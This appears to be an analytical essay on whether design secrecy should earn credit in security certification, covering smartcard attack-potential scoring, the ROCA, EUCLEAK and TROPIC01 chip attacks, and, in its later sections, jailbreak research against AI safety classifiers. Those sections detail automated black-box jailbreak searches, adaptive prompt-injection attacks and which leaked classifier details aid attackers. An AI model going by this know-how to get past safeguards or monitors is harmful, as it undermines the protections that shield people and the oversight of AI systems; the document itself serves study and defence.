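- With a published design, the score is B.
- Secrecy is therefore worth min(K, R).

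In the example, B is 24, K is 9 and R is 4. Classing the design as Restricted would earn 2 points, while Sensitive, Critical and Critical+ would all earn 4. When reverse engineering is rated at 4 points, a developer can't raise the score by moving its files from a Sensitive system to a Critical+ one.

An attack that doesn't need the design also limits how many points secrecy can add. If the chip also had a weakness that someone could exploit without inside information, in an attack rated at 26 points, the chip would score 26 with the design secret and 24 with it published. Secrecy would then add only 2 points. If that attack were rated at 24 points or fewer, secrecy would add nothing.

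The same reasoning changes the earlier comparison of two identical chips, where one scored 25 with a published design and the other scored 31 with a secret one. That comparison assumed that attackers had no easier way to get the design information. If they could recover it by a method that adds only 4 points, the chip with the secret design would score 29, and both chips would be rated Moderate.

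R is small in the worked example because the attack already requires an expert and a bespoke machine, and needing more of each adds only 2 points per factor. R can be much larger when the attack is otherwise easy. Suppose that, with the design in hand, a proficient attacker needs less than a week and standard equipment to find an attack, which comes to 5 points. Anyone can then repeat it within an hour using standard equipment, which adds 2 points. If the design is public, the chip scores 7 points and gets no rating. Recovering the design from the chip takes over a month, an expert and bespoke equipment, so identification rises from 5 points to 15 and R is 10. A Critical+ design therefore earns its full 9 points for secrecy, which is more than half of the chip's new total of 16 and raises its rating to Basic.

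So the method can give the most credit for secrecy to products that have little other protection. These products rely on secrecy as their main defence rather than as an extra layer, which goes against the open design principle.

Another ENISA scoring document, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), comes close to requiring this comparison for larger devices with protective enclosures. It notes that closely guarded information may not obviously help an attacker, and requires the evaluator to explain why a combination of time and expertise couldn't replace it. The smartcard document's rules on knowledge contain no such requirement, although an evaluator who looks properly for the easiest attack path would have to ask the same question.

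### The same secret under other methods

The smartcard method adapts Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which covers IT products in general. According to ENISA, the general method has four classes of knowledge, from Public to Critical, and does not separate identification from exploitation. For smartcards, ENISA split the Critical class into Critical and Critical+ and added the "not practical" class. It also replaced the general tables of points and grades, so a total of 24 is not equivalent under the two methods.

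Two more recent documents, ENISA's method for security boxes and GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), use scales that are easier to compare with the smartcard one. The European Commission's category of security boxes includes payment terminals, the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours, and hardware modules for storing keys. The GlobalPlatform document was written for a certification scheme for chips in connected devices. The table gives the identification points for knowledge.

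| Class | Smartcards | Security boxes | PSA Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitive | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Critical | 6 | No such class | 6 |
| Critical+ | 9 | No such class | No such class |

GlobalPlatform defines Critical information as known to only a few individuals under very tight control, which is almost word for word ENISA's definition of Critical+. The same secret would therefore get 6 points in a PSA evaluation and 9 in a smartcard evaluation. GlobalPlatform also gives no points for open samples, because it assumes that attackers can get chips before the manufacturer has locked them. A vendor that ships only locked chips may argue for extra points.

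The methods also define Sensitive information differently. For smartcards, the class depends on how the developer protects its documents. In the other two, Sensitive information is what an attacker might have to obtain by deceiving employees or by exhaustive reverse engineering, so the knowledge points already include the work of reverse engineering. An evaluator who gave those points and also raised the expertise and equipment levels for the same work would count it twice.

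The tamper-responding enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose for AI chips looks more like a security box than a smartcard. If a scheme scored it by the security-box values, a secret design would normally earn at most 3 points, and publishing the design would take away fewer points than it would under the smartcard values.

To pass PSA Certified Level 2, a chip must resist every attack that scores up to 15 points. The limit is 20 for Level 3 and 24 for Level 4. In one of GlobalPlatform's worked ratings, an attacker disturbs the power supply or clock so that the chip skips a security check as it starts up. An expert needs up to a month to find the right timing, and a proficient attacker can then repeat the attack in a day. Both phases require specialised equipment but only public information. The attack scores 20 in total, so a chip with this weakness fails Level 3.

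If the same attack had needed one document that the vendor releases only under a contract, it would have scored 22 and fallen outside Level 3. The laboratory must still test attacks that score just above the limit, to check the estimate. But if testing confirmed the estimate, the chip could pass despite the weakness, and publishing the document would then make it fail.

Publishing a design will rarely change the level a chip reaches if most attacks need no secret information. GlobalPlatform rates four example attacks on the start-up process, and three of them need only public information. The fourth attack's rating includes 2 points for a Restricted document and totals 12, so the chip would fail every level with or without those points.

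The Common Criteria have a similar effect on what evaluators report. In FMV's *Scheme note 22 vulnerability assessment*, the Swedish certification body explains that evaluators need to report remaining weaknesses only if they belong to the next grade above the one under test. For a product that claims to resist Basic attackers, that means weaknesses at Enhanced-Basic. In principle, points for secrecy could move a weakness from Basic, where it would fail the product, to Moderate, where the evaluator wouldn't have to report it.

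### The case for counting secrecy

The argument for these points is that a resistance rating estimates how much effort a successful attack takes, and some attacks need guarded design information that takes effort to get. If the evaluator leaves that effort out, the rating will understate what an attacker needs to do today. ENISA gives essentially this reason. The more closely a developer guards information, the harder it is for an attacker to retrieve, and the evaluation takes theft and collusion with insiders into account.

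A chip's score can fall for several reasons while the chip itself stays the same, which weakens the complaint that publication can lower a grade "although the product is unchanged". If the price of a machine falls from €250,000 to €150,000, the machine moves from bespoke to specialised, and an attack that uses it in both phases loses 4 points. ENISA expects such changes and plans to update its equipment tables as tools become cheaper. Evaluators also stop giving points for developing a new type of attack once the certification bodies have set a date for this.

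Tool prices fall for everyone at once and in public, so a certification body can follow them. This difference from secrets matters to a buyer because a leak may affect one product overnight without anyone else knowing about it.

The argument also supports fewer points than the knowledge table gives. If the points are for the attacker's effort, they should reflect the easiest way to get the information, which is worth 4 points in the worked example. The other 5 would reward security measures that a rational attacker would bypass.

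### Points for the developer's premises

A common objection is that knowledge points rate the developer's internal security instead of its product. If two companies made identical chips, the one with better locks and fewer people on the access list would get the better score.

The scheme does check how developers protect confidential design information. For Sensitive and Critical information, ENISA requires an audit of the sites where the developer keeps it. The evaluation also covers everyone with access, as well as subcontractors such as the company that makes the masks for printing the circuits. The European Commission's examples of major changes, which require a re-evaluation, include changes to a developer's confidentiality controls that could affect secure development or production. The evaluator is therefore rating the product together with the arrangements that protect its design,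 and an attacker has to deal with both.

The points therefore have a checked basis, but the check is weaker than the one on the chip. An audit establishes that the site meets the requirements, but it can't detect a copy of the design that left the site two years earlier. It also doesn't measure how much time or money a theft would take, so the step from "Critical+" to "9 points" depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the table. ENISA describes the method as an interpretation that draws on evaluation experience and contributions from the smartcard industry.

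The objection would lose much of its force if certificates told buyers how many points came from the protection of documents.

### One leak, many attackers

A second problem is that only one person has to overcome the secrecy. Once they have stolen a design and posted it online, everyone else can get it free. Points for expertise seem different, since every attacker has to be skilled or hire someone who is.

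The two-phase method addresses part of this. Knowledge normally earns points only in identification, which the first attacker carries out, and the evaluator assumes that later attackers receive everything they need in the script. ENISA applies the same reasoning to keys. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all copies of a product share, exploitation earns no points.

Other attackers can also benefit from the first attacker's time and skill. In the worked example, 24 of the 33 points are for identification. Once someone publishes the script, the next attacker faces only the 9 points for exploitation, whether or not the design was ever secret. If knowledge points should be rejected because one success benefits everybody, so should the other identification points. ENISA admits that full sharing is a worst-case assumption, because rival criminal groups may keep a profitable attack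 to themselves. They might keep a stolen design to themselves for the same reason.

But a leaked design does more damage than a leaked script. A script describes one attack, which the developer may be able to block, while a design helps attackers look for all the others. Designs can also leak by accident. An employee can send a file to the wrong address, and the attacker who receives it has spent no effort, whereas nobody discovers a month-long laser attack by mistake. The 9 points estimate the effort a deliberate theft would take, so they are of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who gets the design by luck.

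The reply therefore works if the rating is meant to measure the effort the first deliberate attack takes. A bank that issues ten million cards may care more about how much effort the hundredth attacker needs. It would want the exploitation points on their own, which the public certificate doesn't give.

### Payment for withholding

The remaining objection is that points for secrecy give developers an incentive not to publish. This incentive is smaller than the table suggests because the rating is based on the attack with the fewest points. Withholding information earns nothing if no attack needs it, and otherwise earns at most the points for getting the information another way. A developer with a well-protected chip may gain only a few points from secrecy, but those points matter if they move the chip across a threshold, as when they raise its score from 29 to 31.

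Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to scores. Eurosmart (2025), an industry association, asked the Commission to publish only sanitised versions of Security Targets, the documents that state what each product claims to do, citing the protection of sensitive information. Companies this cautious about describing their claims would be unlikely to publish their circuit layouts even if the knowledge factor disappeared.

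A developer that wants to publish can make up the lost points by improving the product. The published chip in the worked example has 24 points and needs 4 more to match the same chip with a secret design. A protection that made each repeat of the attack take several weeks instead of a day would add 3 points, and one that required an expert instead of a proficient attacker would add 2. Both would make the chip more secure regardless of what attackers knew about it, but they would cost money that a competitor with a secret design could avoid spending.

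These replies reduce the incentive for secrecy but don't remove it. Publication loses points immediately and with certainty, but any gain is slow and uncertain. Because the rating has no factor for outside review, publication can raise the score only if reviewers find and report the lowest-rated attack and the developer closes it before certification. A developer whose chip is just above a threshold therefore has a good reason to get the certificate before deciding whether to publish.

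## What happened to certified products with secret and open designs

Evaluators who give points for secrecy assume that they have found the easiest attack. At least twice since 2017, researchers without access to the design of certified Infineon chips have found attacks that the evaluators had missed.

### Flaws that survived certification

In 2012 the German certification body certified two versions of a smartcard chip from the German chipmaker Infineon, along with a software library that generated encryption keys. Products with this library held certificates at Evaluation Assurance Level 5 or higher, on a scale of 1 to 7. In 2017 a team led by Masaryk University showed that many of the keys could be broken, and named the flaw ROCA.

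The keys were for RSA, an encryption method that relies on two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can split it back into the two primes can calculate the private key. A good generator chooses the primes almost at random. Infineon's library built them from a formula that left far fewer possibilities and a recognisable pattern in the public key. An attacker could spot a weak key and calculate the private key without access to the card. The researchers had no source code, and found the pattern by generating large numbers of keys on cards and studying them.

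*Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* (Svenda, 2025) estimates that the ROCA flaw affected one to two billion chips, including 25–30% of the world's TPMs, the chips that store a computer's own keys. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of Common Criteria certificates by the same research group, linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. A reference to a certified component is a strong sign that a flaw may have spread, but the product may not use the flawed part (*Chain of trust*, 2024), so the 119 cases are unconfirmed.

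Secrecy about components also slowed the response. In June 2017, an incident report from an Austrian health-service provider went to all EU members. It named a company that had built products on the chip but did not name Infineon. Estonia's national identity cards used the same library, but according to Janovsky and colleagues, its government received the information only in early September, close to municipal elections with online voting. Tracing the certificates of the products in the report would have identified more than a hundred other products, but not Estonia's cards, because they contained a different chip. A public list of the products that used each library would have helped, even if the library's code had stayed secret.

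EUCLEAK, the other Infineon flaw, went unnoticed for longer. Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published it in September 2024 and reported that it had gone undetected through 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes it as a subtle information leak in the Infineon chip used in many products, including the YubiKey 5 series, small devices for logging in to accounts. One step in producing a digital signature took an amount of time that depended on secret values. An attacker who opened the device and measured its electromagnetic emissions could recover the signing key and clone the device.

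Roche did not have the library's source code either. He studied a smartcard that had a similar Infineon chip and could run his own software, and then transferred the attack to the YubiKey. NinjaLab had used the same approach in 2021 against Google's Titan security key, which contains an NXP chip. It used public certification reports to find smartcards that had similar chips and were easier to experiment on. ENISA anticipates this method in its rules by asking developers to consider "sibling products".

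The effect of such discoveries on certificates is hard to trace. Janovsky and colleagues could not tell from public records whether a certificate with an unusually short life had been withdrawn or had simply expired. They found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two of them for products with a publicly listed vulnerability. They inferred that vendors mostly end certificates early for other reasons, and they want certification bodies to publish the reason whenever a certificate ends. Fixing the products was slow. When Roche published, Infineon had a corrected library, but as far as he knew it had not yet passed a new evaluation. Owners of existing YubiKeys could not install a fix.

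### A cipher recovered from the chip

MIFARE Classic is an example of a secret being lost rather than of certification failing. NXP and its predecessor Philips sold this contactless card from the mid-1990s for transport tickets and door passes, and kept its cipher secret. In 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had recovered much of the cipher from the chip. They had polished the chip down layer by layer, photographed each layer through a microscope, and used software to recognise the repeated shapes of its logic gates. A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands independently reconstructed the cipher by studying how cards and readers communicated. NXP sued in 2008 to stop that team from publishing, but lost.

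The design had stayed secret for more than ten years, but it offered little protection. The key was only 48 bits long, and weaknesses in the cipher let attackers avoid trying every key. Once the secret was out, anyone could clone cards with cheap equipment. The smartcard method can give this kind of product the most credit for secrecy.

### What these failures leave open

All three cases show that attackers can defeat a secret design without stealing any documents. ROCA and EUCLEAK also show that a laboratory with confidential access can repeatedly miss a serious flaw. This weakens the argument that controlled disclosure to assessors makes wider scrutiny unnecessary.

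These cases don't show that secrecy was worthless. It may have delayed the discovery of EUCLEAK by ten years, or hardly anyone may have been looking. If Infineon had published its formula for generating primes, a mathematician might have noticed the problem within weeks, but there is no way to check. The cases also don't give a failure rate, because secret designs make news when someone finds a flaw, and nobody knows how many others have kept attackers out for 20 years without attracting attention.

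Some failures of secret designs also stay hidden from the public. Trezor, which makes a device for storing cryptocurrency keys, says in *Introducing Tropic Square* (2020) that it found several critical flaws in a Common Criteria certified chip within a few weeks, without special hardware. The vendor said it would not tell its customers, and a non-disclosure agreement stopped Trezor from telling them. Trezor's account is hard to check because it didn't name the chip, and it was announcing a competing one. But the account is consistent with how few smartcard flaws are publicly recorded. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities for all certified smartcards in the main US database of known flaws, one of which was ROCA. They believe the smartcard industry mostly reports flaws elsewhere. A lack of publicly recorded flaws is therefore weak evidence that a chip is sound.

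### What the makers of open chips publish and withhold

The competing chip was TROPIC01, a secure element (a chip built to store keys and resist physical attack). Trezor founded the company Tropic Square to develop it. Tropic Square's *Security Through Transparency* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs as the basis of the design and claims that all design details are public, but it also lists exceptions. The random number generator, tamper sensors and memories come from other companies, which require non-disclosure agreements for their details.

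Tropic Square withholds other details by choice. Its *FAQs* say that publishing the design has no adverse effect on security, but that the company doesn't disclose where it places the detectors for laser and electromagnetic attacks. This exception suggests that the company expects some secrets to slow attackers down.

OpenTitan, which Google and its partners develop, has a similar boundary. Its public repository contains the chip's digital logic, firmware and tests, while analogue circuits and factory-specific parts stay closed. Cramium, another partly open chip, keeps some blocks closed for commercial reasons. Its adviser explains on his blog, bunniestudios, that the factory's contracts forbid publishing the chip's physical layout. The company also prefers proven proprietary components for some functions because the first chips will cost more than $20 million to make, and a fatal bug could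 waste that money. Many start-ups in this business also hope for a buyer, and a freely available design is harder to sell.

### What outsiders found

Researchers built SYNFI, a tool that simulates faults in a circuit, and could run it on OpenTitan because the circuit descriptions were public. They found weaknesses in an encryption block that had no protection against faults, designed countermeasures and contributed them to the project. This happened in 2022, before volume production, so the repair didn't require replacing any chips.

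TROPIC01's first serious flaw came to light after the chip was on sale. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how the security team at Ledger, a competitor of Trezor, used a laser to make the chip run software that Tropic Square hadn't signed. The team proceeded as follows:

1. They read the published code of the coprocessor that checks signatures. A few instructions at the end decide whether a signature passes, and the code makes this comparison only once. A related routine makes it twice as a precaution against faults.
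2. On samples with the laser detectors switched off, they fired at different places while the chip checked a valid signature. Where the check failed but the rest of the chip kept working, they had found the coprocessor.
3. They fired one pulse during the last ten microseconds or so of a check on an invalid signature, and the chip accepted it.
4. They repeated this on a fresh sample with the detectors on. It still worked at some of the same positions, and could work without setting off an alarm.
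5. They used one pulse to load altered software and another to make the chip start it. Both together took about an hour on average.

The published code helped the team decide where and when to aim. Keeping the detector positions secret did not stop the team, because it could find blind spots by experiment. The samples also helped, since the early experiments would have been harder on chips with permanent detectors. An attacker also needs physical possession of the chip, expert knowledge and, according to Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026), laboratory equipment costing more than €30,000.

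Running altered software did not immediately expose everything on the chip. A separate mechanism, which Trezor's Safe 7 wallet uses to verify PINs, releases a secret only in response to the correct input and limits the number of attempts. The Ledger team tried to break it for about a month and concluded that its protection was in the hardware and looked very well designed. Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) reports that the company's engineers then used their deep understanding of the architecture to find a way around it. They told the Ledger team that a way existed but not what it was, and the team resumed work and found one too.

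This episode complicates the case for relying on outsiders. Skilled attackers who had much of the design gave up on a mechanism that its makers could break. They later broke it after learning only that it could be done, so even a brief announcement of a flaw can help attackers. Tropic Square is withholding the details until spring 2027 and expects to have a corrected chip by the end of 2026.

The flaw affects every production chip already sold, and Trezor says it cannot fix the chips in its wallets with a remote update. Tropic Square recommends turning off the mode in which the chip accepts new software. The Ledger team found in tests that another laser pulse forces the chip back into that mode, with a success rate close to 90%. This extra step slowed the attack, but the whole attack still took less than an hour. Openness therefore helped people find the flaw and judge the proposed remedy,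 but it did not make the chips repairable.

The Ledger team's attack on TROPIC01 succeeded about half a year after production began, compared with at least five years for ROCA and 14 for EUCLEAK. But TROPIC01 is a single case, and the flaws differ in kind. EUCLEAK requires precise measurement of a faint signal, while the TROPIC01 attack exploits a comparison that the chip's designers had already chosen to duplicate elsewhere.

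### Did openness cost these chips points?

The makers of open chips complain about certification, but they don't say that their designs lose the points that secrecy earns. Trezor wrote in 2020 that the Common Criteria "discriminate against" free and open-source development, arguing that evaluations give no credit for mass peer review and that a certificate costs vendors hundreds of thousands of dollars. The bunniestudios post discusses at length why chips stay closed but doesn't mention certification points. The abstract of the CCC talk by Tropic Square's Jan Pleskač doesn't connect certification requirements with scoring either.

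TROPIC01's certification status does not settle the question either. Tropic Square's *FAQs* mention evaluations by independent laboratories but not a Common Criteria certificate. Even if the chip had one, its attack scores would not be public.

Svenda provides more direct evidence that the scoring discouraged openness, though it concerns test samples rather than published designs. He lists the obstacles that independent researchers faced around 2000, one of which was that no cards were available for testing, and gives the reason as "minus points in JIL rating". The JIL rating was the forerunner of ENISA's smartcard method, which awards points for guarded samples. Tropic Square, by contrast, gave Ledger's team samples with detectors it could switch off while it learned where to aim.

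The scoring rules imply that publishing a design affects its grade, but no maker's account confirms that this has happened. Other reasons for secrecy may matter more. The adviser to Cramium says a chipmaker may lose tens of millions of dollars in recalls and legal damages if someone traces a flaw to its design, so it has little reason to show the design to anyone. He thinks there is less reason for secrecy when the chip's software can be updated, because a flaw then doesn't necessarily require a recall.

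### What the statistics show

Janovsky and colleagues collected every certificate on the Common Criteria website, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived, because whether certified products have fewer flaws in general can't be judged from individual cases. Their software matched product names to the US vulnerability database. In a manual check of 100 matched certificates, about 89% of the matches were correct. They linked 362 products, roughly 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability, and 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. They left smartcards out of the analysis because the database contained so few smartcard flaws.

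They then tested whether products that faced stricter evaluation had fewer or less severe flaws. The table gives rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that stricter requirements always go with fewer or less severe flaws.

| Requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
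| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Products that were evaluated more strictly have about as many known flaws as others, but their flaws tend to be milder. This relationship is moderate at best, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks. It may also have other causes, because products certified at high levels tend to be simpler and of different types, and vendors can leave awkward parts out of the evaluation. In one certificate that Janovsky and colleagues cite, the network around a security camera counted as trusted, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface.

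The study doesn't sort products by whether their designs were public, so it can't show whether openness helps. It does compare types of flaw, and the eight most common in an earlier study of open-source projects are all among the 15 most common in certified products. Certified products therefore seem to contain the same kinds of programming mistakes as open software, but the comparison doesn't show how often those mistakes occur.

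Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared published flaws and patches in 17 widely used open-source and closed-source packages. He found no significant difference between the two groups and concluded that patching depended more on the vendor's policy than on whether the source was open. This roughly fits Anderson's theorem, in which openness helps attackers and defenders equally. But a sample this small could miss a real difference, and the study counts only reported flaws, so a package that many researchers examine can look less secure because more of its flaws are found.

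### Who does the looking

Publishing a design makes scrutiny easier but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. The SYNFI researchers' analysis of OpenTitan's circuits is the best example of scrutiny that followed from publication, since they could not have done it in the same way without the source. But popular open software can go without much review. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, contained the Heartbleed flaw for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. At the time, the project was receiving around $2,000 a year in donations.

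Tropic Square, which makes TROPIC01, arranged the scrutiny of the chip by discussing an evaluation with Ledger's team and supplying samples. It later sent five more chips so the team could test the proposed remedy. Neither company mentions a fee. Ledger had its own reasons to examine a rival's supplier, and such a team gains prestige from a successful attack. If the two named researchers worked full time from the start of the project on 23 December until their first success on 26 January, they spent about 400 hours. In the earlier illustration based on Anderson's formula, publication needed more than 3,000 extra hours of outside testing to be worthwhile. The illustration assumes that every hour of testing is equally productive, but a few hundred hours from specialists with a laser probably achieve more than thousands from casual readers of the code.

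Secret designs also attract scrutiny when enough people depend on them. University researchers found ROCA and a small specialist company found EUCLEAK, and neither group needed Infineon's permission. Kondziela's team at the security company NCC Group reproduced EUCLEAK in late 2024 as paid work for a client. An obscure product with a published design may get less attention than a famous one with a secret design.

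Researchers who work on a public design can report what they find without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but a vendor's willingness to invite an audit depends partly on what it gets in return. Trezor says it offered to fully audit the certified chip it had broken, and the vendor laughed because the audit would not have counted towards an official certificate.

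## How far secrecy protects the safety mechanisms of AI systems

A secret design has added little protection in tests so far against skilled attackers who can try as often as they like. Researchers broke Infineon's chips without any design documents, and others have broken AI safeguards using only the responses that every customer sees. Secrecy seems to help more when it covers the classifier itself or the outcome of each attempt. It helps least in chips that enforce rules on AI development, because the attacker may own the chips and rival states have to inspect the design before they will trust it.

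### What each detail gives an attacker

The damage from a leaked detail depends on what the attacker can do with it, whether repeated requests would have revealed it anyway, and whether the developer can change it afterwards. The table applies these three questions to a classifier that runs on a company's own servers. The rows on policy text, thresholds and ban rules are based on reasoning, because the experiments described later don't isolate the effect of leaking any of them.

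| Detail | What the attacker gains | Would repeated requests reveal it? | Can the developer change it after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Knows that a refusal may come from a separate filter | Yes if it blocks requests, no if it only records them | Not usefully |
| Architecture | Knows how many components to defeat, and of what kind | Partly, through error messages and response times | Slowly, by building a different system |
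| Policy text | Sees which topics the filter ignores | Roughly, by asking about many topics | The text at once, but a classifier trained on it needs retraining |
| Threshold | Knows how low a score has to be to pass | The number stays hidden, but the attacker sees what passes | In minutes, though a stricter one blocks more harmless requests |
| Training data | Sees gaps, and can train a similar classifier to practise on | No, but the attacker can train an imitation on the responses | By adding data and retraining |
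| Weights | Can practise in private and see exact scores | No, but an imitation may be close enough | By retraining, though some attacks may still work |
| Ban rules | Knows how many blocked requests an account survives | Only by losing accounts | At once |

Some developers publish the details at the top of the table. Anthropic, for example, states that it runs classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time. It also runs more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The offline classifiers send no response to the user, so attackers can learn little about them by trial and error, as with the hidden camera in Swire's model.

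Anthropic has also described the architecture in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The newer system includes probes, which read the main model's internal signals, and exchange classifiers, which judge a request and its reply together. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version inspired by the earlier system, with one classifier for requests and another for replies. Publication therefore made it easier to build a practice target, which helps both attackers and researchers. But outsiders can learn some of the architecture without a paper. McKenzie and colleagues found that programmers using Claude Opus 4 could see which component had blocked a request, and that the same could be inferred for GPT-5.

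The policy text mainly helps a reader find what the policy doesn't cover, and users already find many of those gaps without it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, notes that coverage can be uneven even within one category of misuse. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

A developer can easily change a threshold but may have little room to make it stricter. McKenzie and colleagues set theirs so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider impractically high for most uses. A company that already refuses as many requests as its customers will tolerate can't respond to a leak by making the threshold stricter.

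Training data and weights are more valuable to an attacker. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour more access for outside evaluators. But they accept that an evaluator who works with a classifier learns its weaknesses and how to get around it, and that this knowledge could help adversaries if it leaked.

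Ban rules are good candidates for secrecy. The attacker loses an account with each experiment, and the developer can change the rules at any time without retraining a model.

### What attackers achieve with no inside information

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, used an automated search to attack two commercial safeguards, the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5. The only feedback the search program received was whether the classifier had blocked each request. The team got past the main models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found by hand.

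The search took 660,000 requests and $330 for Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 requests and $210 for OpenAI's. The researchers then asked harmful biology questions that the search had not used, and scored the replies for specific technical detail. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%. With it, GPT-5's average rose to 75.6% and Claude's rose to 25.5%. Claude's average reached 68% when the researchers added basic techniques such as asking again. These averages leave out empty replies.

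People working by hand had done much worse. Anthropic had earlier offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days on a version of the classifiers. Four got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one of the four had a fully universal jailbreak.

The automated attack has limits too. It took months to develop, and Davies and colleagues point out that Anthropic built its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. OpenAI had also exempted the team's accounts from bans, which the repeated blocks would probably have triggered on a normal account.

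Limiting attempts might therefore protect these systems more than hiding their design. If a company closes an account after 100 blocked requests, and half of the 660,000 requests are blocked, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. A well-funded group could do that, but it would cost far more than $330 and create a pattern the company could look for. Publishing the classifier's architecture wouldn't reduce the number of accounts needed unless it helped the attacker find a quicker method.

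Once someone has an attack, it spreads easily. Davies and colleagues developed theirs on a single question and it worked on many others, so many people could use the same text. They withheld the texts, the code and parts of the method. They then watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, and concluded that this would take substantial further work. Secrecy slowed imitators in this case, but the researchers were withholding an attack, not the design of a safeguard.

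The developers could change their classifiers, but fixing the weakness was harder. Both companies had reproduced the attack and were working on defences before the paper appeared in February 2026. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported results for the same method against Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the method evaded the latest deployed classifier 92–100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. These figures are for single exchanges, so they don't show whether account monitoring would have stopped the attacker. The tests may also predate some fixes.

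On the smartcard scale, which was not made for AI safeguards, this attack gets a rough score of 13 points, below the 16 needed for the lowest grade. Experts took more than a month to invent it, which adds 5 points for time and 5 for expertise. Standard equipment adds 1 point in the first phase and 2 in the second. Someone with the finished text can reuse it within an hour, which adds no points. Keeping the safeguard's design secret would add none either, because the attack doesn't require knowledge of the design.

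### When researchers varied what the attacker knew

An attack that succeeds without inside information doesn't show how much easier the information would have made it. Two studies from 2025 come closer to measuring this.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads for its user. Most of the original developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used large computing budgets and held a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences then failed over 90% of the time.

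The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a dummy task, and it relies on the attacker not knowing that task. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON once without giving their search program any information about the defence, and once with full knowledge of its paper and implementation. McKenzie and colleagues varied the attacker's access to their own open-source system. The table shows both sets of results.

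| Defence | What the attacker had | Reported effort | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | No knowledge of the defence | Automated search | 76% |
| MELON | The paper and the implementation | Automated search | 95% |
| Model with two classifiers | A general attack, not adapted to the system | Up to 40 attempts per question | 0% |
| Model with two classifiers | A home-made imitation to practise on | 15 hours on a high-end AI chip, then up to 40 attempts per question | 33% |
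| Model with two classifiers | The real system, which showed which component had blocked each request | 507 hours on such chips | 71% |

The share of attacks that failed against MELON fell from 24% to 5% once attackers knew how it worked. That is a large relative loss, but the defence had already failed about three times out of four while its workings were secret. A rating scheme that allowed at most, say, one attack in ten to succeed would fail MELON either way.

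The difference between 33% and 71% is harder to interpret because the more successful attack had over 30 times as much computing time as well as better information. The less successful attack also had help that a real outsider would lack, since the researchers picked their best candidates by testing them on the target's separate components. They expect this attack to fail against classifiers that check a reply while the model is still writing it. Still, attackers who had to practise on an imitation failed about two thirds of the time, which is the best experimental evidence that keeping a classifier private helps. Their success in the remaining third suggests that some of what an attacker learned from a leaked classifier would still be useful after it was retrained.

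McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike. They also suggest sending each request through every component, even after one has blocked it, so that response times reveal nothing. Both measures would still work if a developer published them, because they limit what the product reveals in use. Evaluators can also test them directly, so a scheme could reward them without giving credit for secrecy.

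Their other advice does depend on secrecy. They recommend that developers train safeguards on private data or build them from unreleased models, and avoid offering closely related models for download or as public moderation services. ENISA's rules on sibling products address the same problem.

The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested give a weaker comparison. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, but attacks succeeded against it more than 90% of the time, as they did against two detectors with known designs. The most resistant detector, against which attacks succeeded 71% of the time, also had a known design. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, so these results are little evidence about a service that hides its scores, and one proprietary product is too small a sample to generalise from.

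The quality of the test made a much bigger difference than secrecy. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. An evaluator who used the fixed set would have given the defence an excellent grade whether or not its design was public. Nasr and colleagues advise AI companies to tell their human testers about every defence in the system. Citing Kerckhoffs, they also assumed that their own attackers knew the defences.

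### Expert time and tests with inside information

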